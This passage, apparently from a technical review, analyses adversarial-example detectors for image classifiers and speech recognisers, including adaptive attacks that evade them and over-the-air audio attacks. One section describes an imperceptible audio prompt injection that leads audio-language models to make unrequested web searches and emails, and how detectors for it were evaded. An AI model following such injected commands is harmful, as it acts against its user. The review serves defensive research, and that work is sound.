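All the adaptive tests use CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-110 classifier, so the ImageNet scores have no adaptive results to compare with. Yun and colleagues start from images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of these images that, after the attack, are still classified correctly or are flagged by the detector.

The most damaging test runs 50 steps of PGD at 8/255 with the objective

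minimise −L(f(x′), y) + λ · S(x′),

where L is the classifier's loss and S the combined score. Ranking has no useful gradient, so the attack replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Each entry is a mean over five runs.

| Weight λ | 5% false positives | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23.4% | 32.9% | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| 0.5 | 22.6% | 30.5% | 51.2% | 73.0% |
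| 1 | 20.7% | 26.0% | 44.5% | 68.5% |

The largest weight tested, λ = 1, does the most damage at every false positive rate, so a larger weight might do more. The runs also vary, with a standard deviation of eight points at λ = 1 and 5% false positives. An attacker who made five attempts on each image and kept the best would succeed more often than the average run. The 21% to 23% is therefore an upper limit.

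In another test, Yun and colleagues used orthogonal projected gradient descent, which avoids having to choose a weight. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Attack detector | 0.01, 5% false positives | 0.01, 50% | 8/255, 5% | 8/255, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined RT and LT | 75.4% | 99.6% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 98.8% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | 62.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 28.2% |

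At the small budget, BEYOND does better with 5% false positives and slightly worse with 50%. It does much worse at the large budget. The orthogonal attack isn't enough on its own, since Bryniarski and colleagues' selective attack on Dense Layer Analysis cut the 62.6% to 17%. Yun and colleagues did not run the selective attack on their detector.

They also measured whether fooling the classifier and lowering RT require opposite changes to the image. On successful PGD examples, the changes are usually opposed, with a median cosine of −0.76 between the two directions (−1 means exactly opposite and 0 means perpendicular). But static PGD pushes images deep into the wrong class, whereas an adaptive attack starts from clean images. There the median is −0.03, so an adaptive attack may be able to avoid the conflict.

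The query-based test uses SimBA, which changes the image in small steps and reads the classifier's output after each one. With 1,000 queries, SimBA cuts the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%, but the robust accuracy with the detector is 97.6%. Yun and colleagues describe this test as a check for gradient masking. However, SimBA never queries the detector, so it is another static attack and can reveal masking only in the classifier.

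#### Pairing with an adversarially trained classifier

With an adversarially trained classifier, robust accuracy under the weighted attack rises to 93.3–93.6% at a 5% false positive rate. The paper lists 93.2% for BEYOND with such a classifier. In a separate experiment, the same kind of pairing reaches only 83.1%, as mentioned earlier.

The gap may come partly from which images are counted. The higher figure covers only images that the classifier labels correctly before the attack, while the formula given with the lower one covers all images. The lower figure also has no reported false positive rate. Whichever figure is right, much of the robustness comes from the classifier, since the detector's robust accuracy is little more than 20% when it protects an ordinary classifier.

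The higher figure doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem. If the classifier had a clean accuracy of 85%, for example, the pair would correctly handle about 79% of all images under attack. Subtracting up to five points for rejected clean images leaves as little as 74%, below the 79% that the best classifier of 2022 reached at half the distance.

### False alarms in use

*A Few Large Shifts* reports a detection rate at 1% false positives for only one attack, FGSM at 8/255. The detector catches 57.7% of that attack's examples at 1% false positives, 86.8% at 5% and 95.4% at 10%.

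Yun and colleagues also calculate the accuracy of the whole system when a share p of inputs are attacks:

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy.

Clean accuracy here counts a rejected clean image as an error. Without the detector, the classifier has a clean accuracy of 92.5% and gets 25.8% of FGSM images right. With the detector set to 1% false positives, the figures are 91.8% and 71.4%. The detector raises overall accuracy only if more than about 1.6% of inputs are attacks. This calculation weights all errors equally, but a missed attack may do far more harm than a rejected clean image.

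The false positive rate can also change when the clean images do. With the threshold set for 5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the detector flagged these shares of altered clean images:

| Change to the clean images | Original threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

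Setting a new threshold on images with the same alteration fixes the false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks the detector then catches. A related calculation, which combines LT with the growth factors and so needs the clean original, suggests that the detection rate can fall substantially. The combination detected 96% of attacks with a threshold set on randomly cropped images, but about 80% with one set on noisy images. A defender would also need to know which alteration to expect. For example, a camera whose images become noisy at night would need a different threshold then.

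### Unseen attacks

RT, LT and BEYOND don't train on attacks, so most attacks are new to them. Detectors that do train on attacks need a separate test on attacks that weren't used in training.

*FeatureLens* (December 2025) uses 51 statistics of the image, such as the strength of its fine detail and the directions of its edges, and nothing from inside the classifier. Its best version averaged 95.2% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.994 when trained on one attack and tested on others. In the worst case, a small neural network trained on CW and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made set of adversarial ImageNet images, had an AUROC of 0.992 but an accuracy of only 86.2%. Its scores still separated clean from adversarial images almost perfectly, but the threshold learned from CW was wrong for DAmageNet.

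The paper has no adaptive test. An attacker could try to keep the 51 statistics normal, much as Bryniarski and colleagues did with the pixel statistics that the steganalysis detector uses.

### Three papers from late 2026

Arash Vashagh and Roozbeh Razavi-Far, of the University of New Brunswick, wrote three papers on attack detectors in October and November 2026. They trained the detectors on PGD attacks and included adaptive attacks in the tests, but the three papers report the results differently.

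#### Response profiles

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* presents a detector for classifiers built on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. The detector measures how well each image matches 70 general phrases in seven categories, such as animals, vehicles and food. A small network then classifies the image as adversarial or clean using 43 statistics of these matches, including how much the matches change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred.

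When trained only on PGD, the detector has an AUROC of 0.901 to 0.998 on four unseen attacks, across three datasets and three versions of the model. With one version on CIFAR-10, its AUROC on CW is 0.904, while a detector trained on CW reaches 0.996. Several of the lowest scores are for an attack that bends the image instead of adding noise.

The adaptive scores are much lower than the static ones. This table compares the two on CIFAR-10. For both, detectors were either tested on the attack they were trained for or evaluated on each attack separately.

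| Attack | Static AUROC | Adaptive AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.989 | 0.824 |
| CW | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| Bending the image | 0.999 | 0.769 |

The drop is approximate because the two experiments use different protocols. Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't give the adaptive attack's loss, budget or number of steps, so a reader can't judge how strong it was. They also don't report adaptive detection rates at a fixed false positive rate, or any adaptive results on Tiny-ImageNet, the third dataset.

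The static scores on Tiny-ImageNet are weak evidence for the method. With one version of CLIP, a detector that just flags low-confidence predictions has a higher AUROC than the method on four of the five attacks, between 0.994 and 1.000.

#### GraphRectify

A detector that reads a classifier's inner layers stops working when someone replaces the classifier. In *GraphRectify*, reusing such a detector unchanged gives an AUROC of 0.299, well below chance. To address this, the method keeps the part of the detector that compares layers with one another and learns small corrections that make the new classifier's layers resemble the old one's.

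The detector is trained on ten-step PGD. The final tests use FGSM, 20-step PGD and versions of APGD and CW, with perturbations limited to 8/255, and every attack targets both the classifier and the detector. The mean AUROC over three datasets is 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. There is no static test, so it is unknown how much the adaptive attacks lower the AUROC.

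The AUROC is 0.836 for single-step FGSM and 0.912 for the APGD version, which takes 100 steps. This is odd, because a longer attack should evade the detector more often. Perturbation waste may explain it, because the attack gives both goals equal weight throughout, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far tried no other balance. Alternatively, if failed attacks were also counted, the AUROC for FGSM may be lower because many of its images barely changed either model's output.

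The detector's accuracy is 70.8% at a fixed threshold of 0.5, with no false positive rate reported. The tests also leave out L2 attacks and transformer classifiers.

#### Signature-guided training

*Learning to Verify* detects attacks with a second classifier, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the original. Training uses PGD to find images that fool both classifiers, and teaches the verifier to label them correctly. The search also makes the internal activity they produce resemble a typical pattern for the target class, called its signature. An image's suspicion score is one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the original classifier's label.

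The table gives results on CIFAR-10 under adaptive attacks. The last column is the share of successful attacks that the detector accepts when it uses a separate threshold for each predicted class.

| Attack | AUROC | Detection at 1% false positives | Detection at 5% | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.8% | 57.2% |
| APGD | 0.791 | 21.5% | 38.6% | 57.5% |
| AutoAttack, then adaptive PGD | 0.792 | 21.5% | 39.0% | 57.1% |
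| CW, L2 budget 3 | 0.645 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 95.6% |

Vashagh and Razavi-Far count APGD and the AutoAttack combination as unseen attacks, but both are closely related to the PGD attack used in training, and the verifier performs almost identically on all three. CW differs more from PGD, and the verifier fails against it, flagging CW examples less often than clean images at a 5% false positive rate.

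The larger budget is probably part of the reason, since a change of 8/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 length of only about 1.7. On STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs, the verifier accepts 37.6% of CW examples. If the images kept their original size of 96 × 96 pixels, a change of 8/255 to every value would have an L2 length of about 5.2, so a budget of 3 would be relatively small.

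Training on adaptive attacks provides nearly all the benefit. Without it, the AUROC for adaptive PGD falls from 0.817 to 0.010 in a test on CIFAR-10. Removing the signatures slightly improves detection, raising the AUROC from 0.791 to 0.832, but the signatures help the verifier label clean images correctly.

The paper gives no static results for comparison, but it directly attacks four older kinds of detector, including the low-confidence test that did well on Tiny-ImageNet. Between 97% and 100% of the attacks got past each of them. On CIFAR-10, the low-confidence test had an AUROC of 0.027. The classifiers and datasets differ, but the result is a reason not to read much into a static score of 0.99.

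### Reporting and robustness since 2022

Reporting has improved since 2022, when MEAD tested five detectors without any attack aimed at them. *A Few Large Shifts* lets readers compare static and adaptive PGD at the same budget and false positive rate. *Learning to Verify* gives detection rates at 1% and 5% false positives, reports how often the attacks fooled the classifier and confirms that they stayed within budget. Reporting is still uneven, even between papers by the same two researchers.

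The evidence for better robustness is weaker. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues reduced the robust accuracy of four detectors to zero at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 5% false positives. The combined RT and LT detector keeps about 21% on CIFAR-10, and the verifier stops about 43% of attacks. But in both cases the designers ran the attacks themselves, and no other team appears to have published an attack on either detector or on the two others from late 2026. *GraphRectify* cites BEYOND and the RT and LT detector but attacks neither. The verifier's designers also tested it only against targeted attacks, which are harder to carry out than untargeted ones.

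The 43% robust accuracy may not improve on that of earlier adversarially trained detectors. One version of Yin and colleagues' detector had a robust accuracy of 37% after experts attacked it in 2020, though the tests differ. Both figures are well below the 73.7% that the best classifier on RobustBench achieves at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 without rejecting any images.

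## WaveGuard and the detection of doctored audio files

WaveGuard applies the idea behind feature squeezing to audio. It alters a recording slightly, transcribes both versions and flags the recording if the transcripts differ too much. *WaveGuard* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2021) tests five ways of altering the sound, all of which caught nearly every static attack that planted a chosen phrase. Three of them failed against an attacker who knew about the defence. To get past the better of the other two, the attacker had to add a sound about 30 times as strong as the one needed to fool an unprotected recogniser.

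### Measuring an attack on a transcript

An attacker who wants a speech recogniser to output a whole phrase has to control many outputs at once, rather than change a single label. The recogniser cuts the sound into short frames, and its network gives each frame a probability for every letter. Carlini and Wagner's audio attack therefore uses a loss that adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the target phrase over the frames, which lets the search find a timing for the attacker's chosen words.

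The usual measure of a wrong transcript is the word error rate:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct text.

If the correct text is "call my sister now" and the recogniser outputs "call my mister", there is one substitution and one deletion in four words, so the word error rate is 50%. The character error rate counts errors in characters instead of words. WaveGuard divides the number of errors by the length of the longer transcript, which keeps the rate between 0 and 1.

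A targeted attack usually counts as successful only if the transcript matches the chosen phrase exactly, but the criterion for untargeted attacks varies a lot. Hussain and colleagues require a character error rate above 0.5, while Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, count any change to the transcript as a success, even one word.

The relative loudness of the added sound in decibels is 20 · log₁₀(peak of the added sound / peak of the recording). Audio files usually store each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The recordings in the WaveGuard experiments typically peak at about 15,000, so an added sound that peaks at 500 is at about −29 dB. Doubling that peak adds 6 dB.

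### Five ways to alter a recording

WaveGuard needs no retraining of the recogniser. It works as follows.

1. Transcribe the recording x.
2. Apply a transformation g to the sound and transcribe g(x).
3. Compute the character error rate between the two transcripts.
4. Flag the recording if the rate exceeds a threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, an attack makes the recogniser output "hey google" for a recording of "this is no place for you". After WaveGuard resamples the audio, the recogniser outputs the original sentence again. The two transcripts have 10 and 24 characters, so turning one into the other takes at least 14 edits. The character error rate is therefore at least 14/24, or 0.58, which is above the threshold of 0.48, so WaveGuard flags the file.

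Hussain and colleagues tested these transformations:

- Quantisation rounds every sample to one of 64 levels, which can erase a faint added sound.
- Resampling keeps 6,000 samples a second instead of 16,000 and fills the gaps by interpolation.
- Filtering turns down the frequencies far above and far below the centre of the recording's frequency range.
- Linear predictive coding (LPC) treats speech as a simple source of sound shaped by a filter, which stands for the vocal tract. For each stretch of 25 milliseconds, it finds the 20 weights that best predict a sample from the 20 samples before it. It then discards the recording and rebuilds the speech by passing random noise through the filter those weights define.
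- Mel inversion reduces the recording to a mel spectrogram, which gives the strength of 80 frequency bands over time, spaced roughly as people perceive pitch. This discards the phase, meaning the exact alignment of the sound waves, so the method has to estimate a new waveform that fits the bands.

A transformation must be strong enough to remove the planted phrase without also garbling the transcription of clean speech. For every transformation except filtering, Hussain and colleagues chose the strength by trying several settings against Carlini and Wagner's attack, so WaveGuard's results against that attack are not results against an unseen one.

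### Scores against four static attacks

Hussain and colleagues used the first 100 test recordings from Common Voice, a public collection of short spoken sentences. Two of their four attacks target the recogniser DeepSpeech. One is Carlini and Wagner's, and the other, called universal, is untargeted and adds the same short sound to every recording. The other two attacks, by Qin and colleagues, target Google's Lingvo recogniser. The first hides the added sound beneath louder parts of the speech. The second is built to survive room echo, but Hussain and colleagues supplied it as a file, like the others, rather than playing it aloud.

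The table gives the AUROC, with the accuracy in brackets.

| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Qin, hidden | Qin, robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.99 (98.5%) | 1.00 (99%) | 0.93 (95%) | 0.92 (88%) |
| Resampling | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.91 (88%) |
| Filtering | 1.00 (99.5%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.92 (86%) |
| LPC | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.91 (83%) |
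| Mel inversion | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 1.00 (100%) | 0.97 (92%) |

The universal attack is the hardest to detect because it distorts the original words instead of replacing them, so the two transcripts WaveGuard compares are more alike. The robust attack planted its phrase in only 47% of the recordings, and the universal attack succeeded on 81%. The detection scores don't separate successful attempts from failed ones.

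The accuracy figures depend on a threshold that Hussain and colleagues set using the same attacks they tested against. They took 50 further clean recordings and made 100 adversarial files per recogniser, 50 with each attack. They then picked the most accurate threshold for each combination of transformation and recogniser, and these thresholds range from 0.26 to 0.48. A defender who had never seen the attacks would have had to choose a threshold some other way. The AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

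The WaveGuard paper also reports very high detection rates for two of the targeted attacks, with no false positives. The test used 100 clean recordings, however, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, a voice assistant that receives 50 commands a day would raise an average of 1.5 false alarms a day.

### The adaptive attack

To evade WaveGuard, an attacker needs a file that gives the target phrase τ both before and after the transformation. Hussain and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of DeepSpeech and of WaveGuard, and used the objective

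minimise ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ) with the peak of δ at most ε,

where δ is the added sound and ℓ falls as the transcript approaches τ. The search runs for 5,000 steps. Whenever both transcripts match the target exactly, it cuts ε by a fifth and continues.

The gradient has to pass through the transformation g, but some transformations, such as rounding, have no useful gradient. The attack therefore runs the real transformation forwards and uses an approximation when computing the gradient. The crudest approximation is to assume that g changes nothing. This was enough against quantisation and filtering, but it failed completely against LPC, where WaveGuard kept 100% accuracy even when the added sound was louder than the speech. Hussain and colleagues then wrote versions of LPC, resampling and mel inversion that have proper gradients, and the attack broke LPC too. Testing with only the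 crudest approximation would have made LPC look unbreakable.

| Transformation | Mean peak of added sound | Relative loudness | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack detector | 81 | −45.3 dB | | |
| Filtering | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.45 | at most 1% |
| Quantisation | 215 | −36.7 dB | 0.11 | at most 3% |
| Resampling | 342 | −32.7 dB | 0.31 | 0% |
| LPC | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.94 | 72% |
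| LPC | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.77 | 45% |
| LPC | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 0.21 | 0% |
| Mel inversion | 500 | −29.4 dB | 0.97 | 91% |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 0.92 | 68% |
| Mel inversion | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 0.48 | 0% |

The paper gives accuracies instead of detection rates, but the rates can be calculated from them if each test had as many adversarial files as clean ones. LPC and mel inversion raised no false alarms, because the thresholds and clean recordings were the same as in the static tests, where neither made any errors on Carlini and Wagner's attack. An accuracy of 84%, for example, would then mean a detection rate of 68%.

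Hussain and colleagues count a transformation as broken once its AUROC is 0.5 or lower. By that rule, LPC and mel inversion hold until the added sound reaches about 15% of the recording's peak. But at a quieter level, −23.5 dB, WaveGuard already misses about a third of the files with mel inversion and more than half with LPC. The attacker also needs the file to be transcribed as the target phrase. At −23.5 dB, the file before transformation gave exactly that phrase in 53% of cases with mel inversion and 72% with LPC. The paper doesn't report how many files did this and also escaped detection.

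An attacker could probably succeed with quieter added sound than the table shows. The search reduces the loudness only after both transcripts match the target exactly, but WaveGuard with mel inversion accepts transcripts that differ by up to 0.33. A search that allowed the same difference might get the added sound quieter. The attack also gave both losses equal weight throughout, which can waste part of the allowed change, as Bryniarski and colleagues found with images.

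It is also unclear whether people would notice the added sound. Hussain and colleagues compare it with the background noise of a quiet room, which is about −31 dB relative to a person talking, and call anything much louder clearly audible. In *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2018) treat −45 to −15 dB as tolerable to the ear, a range that would include the sounds that broke both transformations. A listener might well hear a hiss at −15 dB without suspecting an attack.

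### Why two transformations resisted

Hussain and colleagues give two reasons for the result. First, LPC and mel inversion keep mainly what a listener needs to understand speech, so an added sound survives only if it alters that content, and then people can hear it. Second, an adaptive attack on a speech recogniser has to preserve every letter of the transcript, in order, through the transformation, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to preserve only one label.

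Only the first reason can explain the differences between transformations. The target phrase was just as long when the attacker faced filtering, yet an added sound of 92 was enough there, compared with 81 for no detector. The first reason also fits a separate test in which Hussain and colleagues amplified static attacks. WaveGuard was still about 99% accurate with both transformations even at a peak of 8,000, so loudness alone doesn't help an attacker who ignores the transformation.

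Mel inversion may still resist attacks partly because it makes the attacker's search difficult. It estimates the phase in repeated rounds, and the attacker's gradient has to pass through all of them. Detection with LPC fell from perfect to none when the attack used a better gradient, and a better gradient might also lower the breaking point of mel inversion.

### Later tests of WaveGuard

Wu and Rajan tested WaveGuard on their own attack, which needs no access to the recogniser's internals. It finds the parts of a recording that louder sounds at nearby frequencies make inaudible, then either deletes them or raises them to the edge of audibility. They tested four versions, all static and untargeted, and WaveGuard's AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.56, little better than chance.

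More surprisingly, Wu and Rajan measured an AUROC of only 0.67 on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which Hussain and colleagues, also using DeepSpeech and Common Voice, had detected almost perfectly. The choice of target phrases probably explains most of the gap. Hussain and colleagues planted commands unrelated to the recording. Wu and Rajan used the garbled transcripts from their own attack as targets, and these share many words with the original sentence, so the transcript changes much less when the transformation restores it.

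An attacker can exploit this weakness without knowing the transformation. Suppose the recording contains "do not pay him" and the attack makes it "do pay him". Even if the transformation restores the original perfectly, the transcripts before and after it differ by 4 characters out of 14, a rate of 0.29. That is below all five of WaveGuard's thresholds for DeepSpeech, so the file passes. The attacker needs a recording that is already close to the desired command, but a change this small can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

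No published attack aimed at WaveGuard with mel inversion appears to have improved on the one its designers ran.

### Comparing part of a clip with the whole

Yang and colleagues' detector relies on temporal dependency, the connection between successive moments of speech. It transcribes the first half of a recording separately and compares the result with the matching part of the full transcript. In a clean recording, the two mostly agree. In one of their doctored examples, the full file is transcribed as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but the first half alone is transcribed as "he goes cancer".

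On Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUROC was 0.936 for Common Voice and 0.930 for LibriSpeech, using the word error rate. Yang and colleagues then ran three adaptive attacks. Altering only the first half planted the phrase in just 2% of files. Attacking the two halves separately and joining them failed, because the joined file gave a different transcript. The third attack sought the target phrase in the whole file and the start of that phrase in the first half:

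minimise ‖δ‖² + c · (ℓ(x + δ, t) + ℓ((x + δ)ₖ, tₖ)),

where k marks the part that the detector checks. When attacker and defender both used the first half, the AUROC fell to 0.607. When the defender instead drew the length at random, between 20% and 80% of the clip, it was 0.889. An attack that prepared for three lengths at once lowered this to 0.785. Yang and colleagues concluded that the randomised version was robust.

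Tramèr and colleagues included this detector among the thirteen defences they re-tested in 2020. The original attack often failed even though it had no limit on loudness. They suspected an implementation error, since an attacker who can add any amount of sound should always succeed eventually, but they could not check because the attack code was not public. Their own attack used nearly the same objective and targeted the first 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording together. The target for each part was the start of the phrase, cut to the number of letters the recogniser was currently producing for that part.

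This attack planted the phrase and fooled the randomised detector every time. The median peak of the added sound rose from 41 without the detector to 46 with it, or about 1 dB. In the WaveGuard experiments, mel inversion raised the mean peak by about 30 dB. The original test used a correct objective, unlike the tests in the image cases from the same study, so a correct objective is not enough to show that an adaptive test is strong.

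Yang and colleagues' results on transformations show the same effect. To attack a recogniser that rounded samples to multiples of 256, they needed an added sound at −9.5 dB on Common Voice. Hussain and colleagues got past much coarser rounding, in steps of about 1,000, with an added sound at −36.7 dB.

### Comparing several recognisers

A defender can also compare transcripts from different recognisers instead of altering the audio. Zeng, Su and colleagues (2018), in *A Multiversion Programming Inspired Approach to Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples*, transcribe each file with the recogniser they want to protect and one or more others. They convert the transcripts into phonetic codes, so that "their" and "there" count as equal, and score the similarity of the codes from 0 to 1. A low score suggests an attack that works on only one recogniser.

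One detector protected an early version of DeepSpeech by comparing its transcripts with those from Google Cloud Speech, Amazon Transcribe or a slightly later version of DeepSpeech. The test set had 2,400 clean recordings and 2,400 adversarial files, 1,800 from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 600 from an attack that needs no access to the recogniser's internals. With thresholds set on the clean recordings alone, each of the three comparisons on its own detected at least 99.83% of the attacks, with false positive rates between 3.9% and 4.8%.

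All of those files were made to fool only the early version of DeepSpeech, so the result mainly shows that audio attacks of the time didn't work on other recognisers, or even on the next version of DeepSpeech.

Zeng and colleagues considered an attack that fools several recognisers, but they simulated it without making any sound files. They drew a similarity score from the clean recordings for each recogniser that the simulated attack fooled, and from the real attacks for each of the others. A system with all three comparisons, trained on ordinary attacks, caught 99.83% of cases in which one comparison recogniser was fooled. With two fooled, it caught between 30% and 65%. Training on simulated cases helped only when they resembled the test cases. Some mismatched pairs of training and test cases left detection at 10% to 16%.

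If an attack made all the recognisers output the same phrase, their transcripts would agree as closely as they do for clean speech, and the detection rate would fall to the false positive rate. An attacker with white-box access to every recogniser could attempt this by minimising the sum of their losses, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2017 with copies of a network under dropout. This is harder with the commercial recognisers because their internals are private.

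*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) weakens the assumption that an audio attack works on only one speech recogniser. Its attack alters features of the speech and rebuilds the sound from them. Files made using the small version of OpenAI's Whisper also caused errors in the tiny and large versions and in HuBERT and Wav2Vec2, two recognisers of a different design. However, the paper measured word error rate, which doesn't show whether the recognisers made the same errors. A detector that compares transcripts fails only when they do, because different errors make the transcripts disagree and trigger an alarm.

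The method may raise many false alarms on poor recordings. Zeng and colleagues made 118 untargeted "attacks" by adding noise until the recogniser got more than 80% of the words wrong, though people could still follow the speech. The detector flagged over 90% of them. If it flagged a noisy recording that nobody had doctored, a defender would probably count that as a false positive. The method also needs an accurate comparison recogniser. With Kaldi, a less accurate one, detection accuracy was below 80%.

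### Current speech and audio-language models

Newer detectors look at the recogniser's probabilities as well as its final text. *DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) measures how uncertain the recogniser is at each moment and how sharply its probabilities change from one moment to the next. Its mean AUROC is 0.99 for distinguishing targeted attacks from clean recordings and 0.97 for distinguishing them from noisy ones. The paper's adaptive attacks get past the detector but produce much noisier files, which Pizarro and colleagues propose to catch by filtering.

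*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (2026) compares a recogniser's output at different levels of numerical precision, so it doesn't need a second recogniser. The English test used 200 adversarial and 200 clean recordings, and the German test used 100 of each. The AUROC exceeded 0.90 for two older kinds of recogniser but was lower for Whisper and other transformers. A hybrid version reached at least 0.98. With 200 clean recordings, a threshold for 1% false positives would depend on the two highest clean scores. Tramèr and colleagues had already cut the accuracy of a similar defence for images, built from networks of different precision, to 1.5% by attacking the networks' average output.

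Audio-language models answer questions about sound or carry out spoken requests, so an attacker can target the model's actions instead of a transcript. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered files that a user might upload, such as a meeting recording, without knowing what the user would ask. The attack shapes the added sound to resemble room echo. Across 13 models, its average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% depending on the type of misbehaviour, which included web searches and emails that the user hadn't requested.

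Chen and colleagues tested several attack detectors against this one attack. Asking the model to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks with 4% false positives. Hiding part of the audio from the model and measuring the change in its output gave an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.85.

Chen and colleagues tested four of WaveGuard's transformations (quantisation, resampling, filtering and LPC), and all scored below 0.6. They changed WaveGuard for the test because a model that answers freely has no correct transcript to compare. They replaced the character error rate with the difference between the model's raw output scores before and after the transformation. They didn't test mel inversion, the strongest of the five transformations, so the result is weak evidence of how WaveGuard would do on a current speech recogniser.

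The paper's best detector measures how much attention the model pays to the audio file compared with the user's request, since the attack works by drawing attention to the file. It detected 93% of attacks (its recall), and 98% of the files it flagged were attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker made the file draw less of the model's attention. The attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points, while recall dropped to 69% and the share of flagged files that were attacks dropped to 90%. If the test had equal numbers of clean and adversarial files, these figures imply that the false positive rate rose from about 2% to 8%. The attacker changed only one setting and did not include the detector's score in the attack's objective, so an attack optimized against this detector could well push recall below 69%.

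## Attacks on speech systems played through a loudspeaker

WaveGuard's designers tested it only on sound files, but smart speakers and many other systems listen through a microphone. To attack these systems, someone has to play the adversarial sound aloud, and the attack must still work after the loudspeaker, room and microphone have changed the sound. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection*, Wang, Lei and colleagues (2025) played attacks on speaker-verification systems through loudspeakers, recorded them on phones and built a detector with an error rate of 11.2%. But they don't describe playing and recording clean speech in the same way, so their detector may be recognising playback rather than the attack.

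### From the loudspeaker to the microphone

Most loudspeakers and microphones cover only the range people can hear, about 20 to 20,000 Hz, so any part of a perturbation outside that range is lost. The equipment and surroundings add noise. The room adds echoes, which are weaker copies of the sound that bounce off walls and furniture and reach the microphone after the direct sound.

The impulse response h of a room is the recording a microphone would make of a single click. Any other sound x reaches the microphone as, approximately, the convolution of x with h:

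x_h(n) = h(0) · x(n) + h(1) · x(n − 1) + … + h(M − 1) · x(n − M + 1),

where x(n) is the n-th sample and M is the length of the impulse response. Each recorded sample is therefore a weighted sum of the current sample and earlier ones. In an invented example, h is (1, 0, 0.5), so an echo at half strength follows the direct sound two samples later. If an attacker adds 2, 0 and −1 to three successive samples, the microphone receives 2, 0, 0, 0 and −0.5. The echo of the first value has cancelled the third, and a change the attacker never planned arrives at the end.

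The impulse response depends on the room's size and contents and on the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, so an attacker can hardly predict it exactly.

### Preparing for many rooms at once

Attackers deal with this by making a sound that works on average over many rooms, using expectation over transformation, the same averaging that Roth and colleagues used for random noise. Leaving out a penalty for loudness, the objective is to

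minimise the average, over impulse responses h and noise w, of ℓ(h ∗ (x + δ) + w, t),

where ∗ stands for convolution and ℓ falls as the transcript approaches the target t.

Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, attacked DeepSpeech this way with 615 recorded impulse responses, and kept the added sound between 1,000 and 4,000 Hz. They hid three phrases, such as "open the door", in two short music clips and played them about half a metre from a microphone. For each of the six combinations of phrase and clip, they played about 500 intermediate versions ten times each and selected one that worked every time. The added sound was strong, at 5% to 95% of the music's power. Up to 56% of listeners noticed something odd, but none heard the hidden phrase unprompted.

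Using the frequency limit and the noise without the impulse responses still produced a working example, but the added sound had more than twice the power of the music.

*IMPERIO* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on the speech recogniser Kaldi that simulates a new box-shaped room, up to 15 metres long, after every ten gradient steps. In a real laboratory, with the loudspeaker about three metres from the microphone, 5 of 20 adversarial examples could produce the exact target phrase. In three other rooms, one or two of 20 worked when nothing stood between the loudspeaker and the microphone. With the direct path blocked, the only success came from a loudspeaker outside an office with its door open. Transcripts generally got further from the target as the distance grew from one metre to six, though not steadily.

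Low success rates like these can still be enough for an attacker, who can make a batch of examples and keep the ones that work. Surprisingly, examples tailored to the laboratory did worse than the general ones, with 2 successes in 20, though the numbers are small.

Playback still constrains attackers. Protopopov (2026), in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, notes that people can typically hear attacks played through a loudspeaker. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, which only has to cause transcription errors, gave a word error rate of 78.23% after playback. Clean speech played and recorded in the same way gave 7.45%, so playback alone explains few of the errors. Tests of attack detectors also need to compare attacks with clean speech that has been played and recorded in the same way.

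### The AdvSV 2.0 recordings

A speaker-verification system checks whether a speaker is the person they claim to be. It compares a new recording with an earlier one of that person, and accepts the speaker if the similarity exceeds a threshold. Wang, Lei and colleagues, from Huawei and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, altered one person's speech so that the system would accept it as another's. After playback, the altered speech only has to be accepted as the other person's, whereas an attack on a speech recogniser has to preserve every word of a phrase.

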